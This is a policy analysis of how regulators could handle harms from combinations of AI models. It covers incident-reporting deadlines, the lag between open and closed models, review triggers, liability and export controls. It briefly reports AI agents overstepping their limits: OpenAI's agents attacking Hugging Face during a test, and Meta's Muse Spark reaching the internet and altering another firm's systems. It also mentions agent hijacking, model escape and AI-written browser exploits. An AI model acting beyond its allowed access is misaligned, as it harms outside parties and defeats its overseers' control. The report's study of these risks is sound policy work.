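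Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
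| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Suppose criminals disable a power company with an attack, using F to help plan it, W to write the code and N to carry it out. Indirect involvement counts, so if the developers of F and N have both signed the Code, each must report within two days of learning about its model's part in the attack. W's developer has no such duty under the Code if W is below the threshold for systemic risk.

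The Code doesn't assign a lead reporter or require one company to alert the others. F's developer may never connect a few questions about control software with a blackout, and its deadline starts only when it makes that connection. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its agents were probably responsible, so a five-day limit of this kind would have started only after that week.

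Each company must report what it knows of the chain of events and record what it doesn't know. The AI Office could combine these partial accounts, but only if it realises that they concern the same attack. A shared incident number would help, and so would requiring the first company to name any other models it suspects were involved. The Office could then ask those models' developers to preserve records they would otherwise routinely delete.

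### The NTIA's monitoring cycle

In its 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA proposed that the federal government monitor the risks. NTIA's *Recommendations* describes a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it against thresholds, and acting when the risks are high enough. For each risk, the government would keep at least one early indicator, a threshold for it, and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be a model's score on a test, the number of people using a system, or the availability of a material needed for a weapon.

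The abilities of today's closed models are one early indicator of what open models will be able to do. The NTIA calls the time between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway". A government that waits until an open model has a dangerous ability has missed its best chance to act, because nobody can then remove that ability from every copy.

This approach would detect a better version of W sooner than the Code would, because it covers all available models. But it is only advice, with no deadlines or duties for any particular company, and the NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to carry out much of it. The two approaches would work better together. A public institute could test new models against the conditions that developers list in their Model Reports, and tell a developer when a condition has been met.

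### How long an assumption about open models lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would have raised the estimate to six months. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

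The lag that AISI published in July covers only hacking. It was four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated company network. For most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. The simulated network had no defenders, so the tests don't show how far either kind of model would get against a company that actively defends its network.

Even a lag of several months may make only a modest difference to what an attacker can do. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a WIRED report on tests by the evaluation company Vals in two simulated networks. A DeepSeek model with public weights met 73% of the objectives, and an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

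Suppose F's developer releases it on 1 January. F is the first model that can turn a description of a software flaw into working attack code, but it refuses to do so. It does explain published flaws, because defenders need explanations. The developer's safety case (its written argument that the release is safe) assumes that no open model can turn those explanations into working code.

| Date | What happens |
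|---|---|
| 1 January | F goes on the market |
| 1 May | An open model has the skill, if the lag is four months |
| 1 July | F's six-month report is due, unless F is exempt because it hasn't changed |
| 1 August | An open model has the skill, if the lag is seven months |
| 1 January, a year after release | The annual framework review is due |

If the lag is four months, the safety case fails two months before the first scheduled report. If it is seven months, the safety case fails one month after that report, which would have shown no problem, and five months before the next scheduled check. The lag starts when any closed model first has the skill, which may be before F's release. If a rival's model had the skill on 1 November, an open model might have it between 1 March and 1 June.

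F's developer should therefore give the assumption an expiry date, such as 1 April, and stop relying on it after that unless a new test supports it.

SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Drew Dennison, a co-founder of Semgrep, said in July that no open model was close to Anthropic's Mythos at producing working attacks from suspected flaws. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. This task was easier than the one Dennison described, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. But a developer who concluded from his remark that open models couldn't write working attacks would have been wrong within four months.

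### Four review triggers for N

A review trigger is an event, stated in advance, that reopens a release decision. The table lists four triggers for N, with illustrative thresholds. The response to a trigger depends on how much access people have to N.

| Trigger | Hosted app or API | API with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model or tool can now do N's part in 50 of 100 test frauds | Repeat the combination tests within two weeks; until then, give mailboxes only to verified firms | Also pause new training on payment letters | Repeat the tests; warn banks; hold back the next version's weights |
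| N's most dangerous combination succeeds 10 points more often than at release | Limit the number of correspondences per account; if that isn't enough, remove the mailbox | Also withdraw customised versions that fail the test | Publish the result without the method; ask hosting companies to restrict mailbox use |
| Someone has used N with another system in a confirmed fraud | Block the account, keep the records and alert the other developers | Also check what the customer trained N on | Help investigators identify the copy; ask hosting sites to remove it |
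| More than a quarter of N's messages go to other agents | Repeat the multi-agent tests; meanwhile, limit the length of exchanges | Also test the most popular customised versions | Ask marketplaces for figures, because the developer has none; publish safer settings |

A sudden change to an API may break a customer's payroll or order system, so the developer should tell customers in advance which features it might switch off in an emergency.

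The trigger for new models also covers tools, because better software around an old model can matter as much as a new model. Dennison said the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from such software, not from the choice of model.

The threshold is 10 points because a lower one, such as 3 points, would trigger many unnecessary reviews by chance. Suppose N's most dangerous combination succeeds 25% of the time, and the developer measures this in 300 runs at release and 300 runs later. Even if nothing has changed, the second result will be at least 3 points higher about one time in five, but at least 10 points higher only about one time in 400.

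### What remains after the weights are public

If N's weights are public, a review can't lead to a recall, but it can still lead to useful action.

The developer can issue a warning, which should name the people who can act on it, such as banks' fraud teams, and tell them what to look for. For the invoice fraud, the signs might be a change of bank details followed by unusually patient replies to every question. Warnings are less useful to people who can't respond quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

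Better defences also help, whichever model the attacker uses. The NTIA suggests better filters for deceptive emails and restrictions on the materials for dangerous objects that a model could help someone make. In the Firefox case, shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users would leave attackers less time to exploit the flaw.

Defenders can best do such work in the months before an open model catches up, provided they can use the stronger closed models. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with Chinese technology firms. The gain was only about 40% when the comparison was with 26 large non-Chinese firms. The effect of early access is uncertain because the two estimates differ and Anthropic chose the 13 firms.

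Hosting companies can remove altered copies or filter the requests they process, although this doesn't affect people who run N on their own machines.

The developers of closed models can change what their models contribute. In the original invoice case, N and W succeeded 15% of the time without F and 40% of the time with it. If F's developer could stop F from helping, the success rate would fall back to 15%, even though nobody can recall N or W. The developer might do this by letting only verified businesses ask for long lists of who supplies whom. Honest market researchers would then have to prove who they are, and the benefit would last only until an open model could do the research as well as F. N's developer should therefore have a contact at F's developer before publishing N's weights.

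### How reviews fail

A useful trigger specifies the test, the score and the person who decides. If the trigger is vague, people can argue about whether it has been met. Suppose F's developer had promised a review "when an open model catches up on cyber". According to Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 would have met that condition in June. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The developer could have picked whichever result it preferred.

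Model size is easy to specify precisely, but it is a poor trigger for review because a newer, smaller model can outperform an older, larger one. The NTIA gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which did better on several benchmarks than Llama 2 70B, an older model almost nine times its size.

Triggers also fail when nobody checks them. AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks during 2025 but published its first analysis only in July 2026, so a developer relying on AISI's public figures would have had none for more than a year. N's developer should put someone in charge of each trigger and set dates for checking it. If the information will come from a bank or a marketplace, the developer should get that company's agreement to provide it before the release.

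Too many reviews can be as bad as too few, because staff who must review everything will soon start copying the previous report. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, about four weeks, for most full evaluations. If every new open model triggered a full evaluation, N's developer would often have to start the next before finishing the last. For example, Epoch AI's list has open models released on 2 April and 20 April 2026.

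Three small tests can decide which new models need a full review. When a model comes out, N's developer could have it try each part of the fraud, and run the full combination only if the model does some part better than the current reference set.

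## Comparing the policy options

Tests and review triggers help only if someone has to use them, so a rule needs a point of control where somebody can enforce it. The invoice fraud involves several of these points. The developers of F and N decide what to release and whom to serve. A website stores W's weights, and the fraudster may rent a server to run them. A mail provider carries N's letters, and a bank moves the money.

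The seven options below use different points of control, and a government can combine them. Many are American proposals with uncertain prospects. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats then won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI.

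### Keep judging one model at a time

A government could make today's approach binding. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could approve a change to that threshold.

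Anthropic has shared a narrower draft with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under this draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it poses a near-term risk that meets California's thresholds for catastrophic harm. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A law with this wording should specify whether a risk counts when another company's model supplies half of the attack.

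Rules like these are enforceable because few companies can train such models, and those companies can afford the tests. The model also still limits what people can build with it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known gains from added software, such as Big Sleep, Google's system for finding software flaws, involved models at or near the frontier.

But they argue that improvements outside the model let more people reach a dangerous level of ability. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). A second model can also be such an improvement, and testing N alone would miss it.

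A defender of single-model rules could reply that the test can change from what a model can do to what a person with given resources could get from it in a given time, a shift that Goemans and colleagues describe. But if those resources include F and W, the developer is already testing a combination.

### Make developers test against a reference set

A law could explicitly require tests of how a new AI system interacts with those already deployed, as drug regulation does for new medicines. In 1998 Roche withdrew mibefradil, a blood-pressure drug, about a year after its American approval, because it interacted dangerously with more than two dozen other medicines.

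Drug companies can't test a new medicine with every existing one, so they find out which enzymes break it down, then give it to volunteers with a few standard drugs that affect those enzymes. Itraconazole, for example, is an antifungal that strongly blocks an enzyme involved in breaking down many common medicines. If itraconazole raises the new drug's level in the blood, doctors can be careful with other drugs that block the same enzyme, even if nobody has tested those pairs.

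In a reference set for AI, each model would similarly represent a role in a written scenario, such as research or letter-writing. The comparison with drugs is limited because there is no equivalent of biochemistry for predicting which models will work well together. AI models can also acquire new tools after approval, unlike a drug such as itraconazole.

The main objection is the cost to small developers. A start-up whose model translates recipes shouldn't have to run invoice-fraud tests with 20 partners. Cheap screening tests, like those that decide when a release needs a full review, could exempt it from the remaining tests.

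A duty on developers also has to define who counts as a developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider people who modify other companies' models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions, so regulating everyone who changes a model would be unworkable and would drive out small firms. Williams et al. recommend starting with voluntary guidance and a duty on original developers to consider likely modifications. Original developers can do less about modifications if their weights are public.

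If that isn't enough, Williams and colleagues suggest direct duties only for people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reasons to think the risk may be unacceptable. They would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that new safeguards control it.

This rule would cover someone who strips the refusals from a frontier model, but not someone who does the same to W, because W was never regulated. It could cover W by including every model in the reference set. Finding an anonymous uploader would still be hard, so the hosting site would have to remove the file.

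### Have a public body run the combination tests

A public body could maintain the reference set and test the combinations itself. The Bank of England tried something similar in 2023 and 2024, when it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms how they would react to the same market shock. An ordinary stress test assesses whether one bank would survive a recession, but this exercise let the Bank check whether the firms' plans were compatible. For example, selling bonds to raise cash may be prudent for one fund, but it fails if every other fund is selling too.

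A public tester could also have access to closed models that rivals can't get. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code and weights on request. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, describes Senate talks about letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. An auditor with that power could run N with F without permission from F's developer.

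Such a body would need far more money than the American testing centre's $10 million a year. One possible model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded body that supervises American brokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator for AI. Industry funding would pay for more testers, but they might hesitate to upset the companies that pay them.

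Critics worry more about the power of a body that can veto releases, since it may block useful models out of caution or for political reasons. In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". One answer is to let the body test models but leave any ban to a court. The senators were discussing a role for federal courts, and Anthropic's draft requires one.

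### Let the results decide how open a release may be

Test results can also set the widest access a developer may offer, as in the tiers of *Beyond the Binary*. Open models would then need the same tests as closed ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues for this in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, using Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would make little sense to exempt that version from review just because Meta can't withdraw it.

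This is the only option that acts specifically on the irreversible step. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require an ability to shut down the most powerful systems, but no developer can shut down other people's copies.

The law on restricting weights is unsettled. In January 2025 the US government imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule exempted published weights. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing those controls.

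In June 2026, the administration used a private letter to restrict Anthropic's models. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to the Harvard Law Review, whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export is still an open question.

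A government can stop a hosted model within hours. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check who downloads them, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

In the United States, licensing also faces the constitutional objection that model weights may be protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A short deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would be sensible protections even if weights turn out not to be speech.

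Foreign developers remain the hardest problem. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give China a reason to cooperate. China has proposed its own export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads them as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. If it does, the models already published will stay in circulation.

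### Regulate the places where agents act

W is one of those models, so release rules come too late for it, but rules for the services that agents use can still apply. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that AI systems interact with the world through cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring tools, and that these get too little attention in the debate over chip exports.

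MacCarthy wants to ban dangerous open models by acting against the websites that store them and the cloud companies that run them. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people also get around bans on other harmful goods, but those bans still make the goods harder to get and less attractive. That is probably true for casual users. But if W is small enough to run on the fraudster's own computer, he needs a host only once, to download it.

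Cloud companies could also watch for misuse. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining weak signals, so that flagged content together with an unusual burst of computing might justify checking a customer's records. They admit that privacy law and cost may be obstacles, and that nobody has studied the feasibility in depth.

For fraud, the bank is a better point of control. It can delay the first payment to a new account without knowing which models wrote the invoice. Relying on the bank also gives the work to an organisation that can do it. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for not considering whether the organisation using an AI system can manage its risks. A small firm may have one bookkeeper rather than a multinational's lawyers and auditors, so it is better off if its bank checks payments than if the law requires it to inspect every agent that writes to it.

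Compulsory agent identifiers would help both banks and shops, but they also raise the question of which agents a shop may turn away.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop from a customer's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the store. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string", a short text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

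In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant off Amazon, but an appeal prevented the order from taking effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

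The case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under a 1986 anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, with help from Perplexity. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes their description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

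The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of use. A court could also rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers, as N might.

A compulsory identifier would give Amazon the information that Perplexity withheld. Amazon could use it to exclude thieves, but also rivals' shopping agents, which ignore its advertising. The judges took competition seriously, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). A law that makes agents identify themselves should therefore limit the reasons for which a large platform may refuse them, allowing refusals over fraud or overloaded servers but not because an agent ignores advertisements.

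### Make developers liable for harm they cause together

Liability applies after the damage has occurred. Suppose a court holds all three developers responsible for a false invoice that cost a firm €2,000. It could divide the loss in proportion to the Shapley values, which were about 12.7 of the 40 successes for N, 10 for F and 17 for W. N's developer would pay €633, F's €508 and W's €858.

Many legal systems also let a victim claim the full amount from any one of several responsible parties, and that party must then recover the rest from the others. If W's developer is bankrupt or can't be found, the other two have to cover its share, so N's developer pays about €1,110 and F's about €890. This gives both of them a strong reason to test their models with W, though it may seem harsh.

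Williams and colleagues note that liability can deal with dangers no regulator foresaw, and that it costs developers less when nothing goes wrong. But victims know far less than developers about how the models work, so they may be unable to prove carelessness. A small firm that has lost €2,000 won't hire an expert to prove it. The law could presume that a developer is responsible unless it can show records of adequate testing.

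Courts would also have to decide what counts as careless. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products. According to Reason, developers would be liable if their failure to take reasonable care was a "proximate cause" of harm, meaning one close enough for the law to hold them responsible. N's developer would argue that it had met every existing standard and that a criminal had chosen to combine the models. That defence would be weaker if the standard required a combination test that the developer had skipped.

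Liability can also fall on the wrong companies. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Under that rule, a company would be liable for hosting a harmless Chinese translation model, but not for hosting an American model that had been modified to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Let developers share results and warnings

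If N's developer discovers that F supplies the customer lists for the fraud, it should tell F's developer. But the two developers are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Invoice fraud wouldn't obviously qualify. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic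 And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the Banks–Schiff text had been added.

An antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspected the companies of "moat digging", or using safety to keep out new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found the same worry among some smaller technology firms.

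The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A warning that F produces customer lists for fraudsters is similar, but an agreement to delay both N and F until spring is different because the statement doesn't settle questions of release timing. Existing laws that protect joint research only partly protect such agreements, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

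Updated guidance would probably be enough for warnings and test results. Joint decisions about release dates or safety thresholds deserve more suspicion. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes antitrust protection that would let large rivals cooperate. In return, companies that wanted this protection would have to release capable open-weight models to the public on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

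The trade could also make agents safer to deal with, if American open models replaced less secure ones. The institute cites a 2025 government test in which attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. But every scheduled release adds a model that could be combined with the closed models already in use, and a timetable puts pressure on the evaluator to approve. The institute thinks few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. The scheme would work better if a developer could postpone a release after poor results in a combination test without losing its protection.

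### How the options compare

| Option | Catches combinations? | Reaches open weights? | Works across borders? | Burden on small developers | Information still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model rules | No | Before publication, if the rule includes them | Only for models offered in the country | Low, with a high threshold | How much a determined user can get from the model |
| Tests against a reference set | Yes, for the partners tested | Before publication | Only for models offered in the country | High, unless cheap tests come first | Which partners will matter after release |
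| Public testing body | Yes, including closed rivals | Yes, since it can download them | It can test foreign open models but not stop them | Low | Which partners will matter after release |
| Access tied to tested risk | Yes, if the tests do | Before publication | Poorly without agreements | Medium | How test scores translate into harm |
| Rules where agents act | Often, without identifying the models | Yes, when they use a regulated service | Yes, for foreign agents that use local services | Low for developers; higher for small platforms | How to tell harmful agents from honest ones |
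| Joint liability | After the harm | Only if someone can find and sue the developer | Poorly | High, because one claim could ruin a firm | How much each model contributed |
| Shared results and warnings | Only if someone has tested for them | Warnings help; recalls are impossible | Partly | Low, if small firms can join | Little; sharing helps to fill the gaps |

### Two packages for N, F and W

Suppose one country concentrates on regulating releases and another on regulating services. In the first, a public body maintains the reference set, developers test their models against it, and the results limit how open a model may be. The second keeps single-model rules for releases but requires agent identifiers, makes banks check first payments, and holds developers jointly liable.

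In the country that regulates releases, the stronger N must stay behind a monitored API. In the country that regulates services, N passes its solo test and the developer publishes its weights. Suppose the banks there stop half of all otherwise successful frauds, whichever models the fraudster uses. The table shows illustrative numbers of successful frauds per 100 attempts.

| | Release package | Services package |
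|---|---|---|
| Before N | 12 | 6 |
| After N's release | 25 | 23 |
| After a foreign developer publishes a model as good as N | At least 44 | 23 |

The two packages do about equally well at first, but the release package loses most of its effect once an equally good open model is available. The services package keeps working, and it also reduces the fraud that F and W made possible before N existed. With both packages in force, N's release would lead to 12 or 13 successes, about as many as there were before N existed and with neither package in force.

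The result is different if criminals use the same three models to attack a power company. They don't need a bank to approve a payment, and they won't present an identifier. Under the services package, N's weights are public, and liability only compensates victims after a blackout. Under the release package, N's developer can watch for the attack and block the account, at least until an open model is as capable as N.

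The services package again handles contact between agents better, because a marketplace can watch all the agents that trade on it, including those built after N's release, for prices that rise together. Neither package prevents a faulty update to N from stopping thousands of businesses on the same morning, unless someone also counts how many businesses depend on N.

Both packages would also have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own test involving an unreleased model. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky, non-public uses of advanced models.

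A small foreign firm that trains a cheap model on N's answers could also escape both packages. It may never offer the model in either country, and its customers may send false invoices to businesses whose banks don't check first payments.
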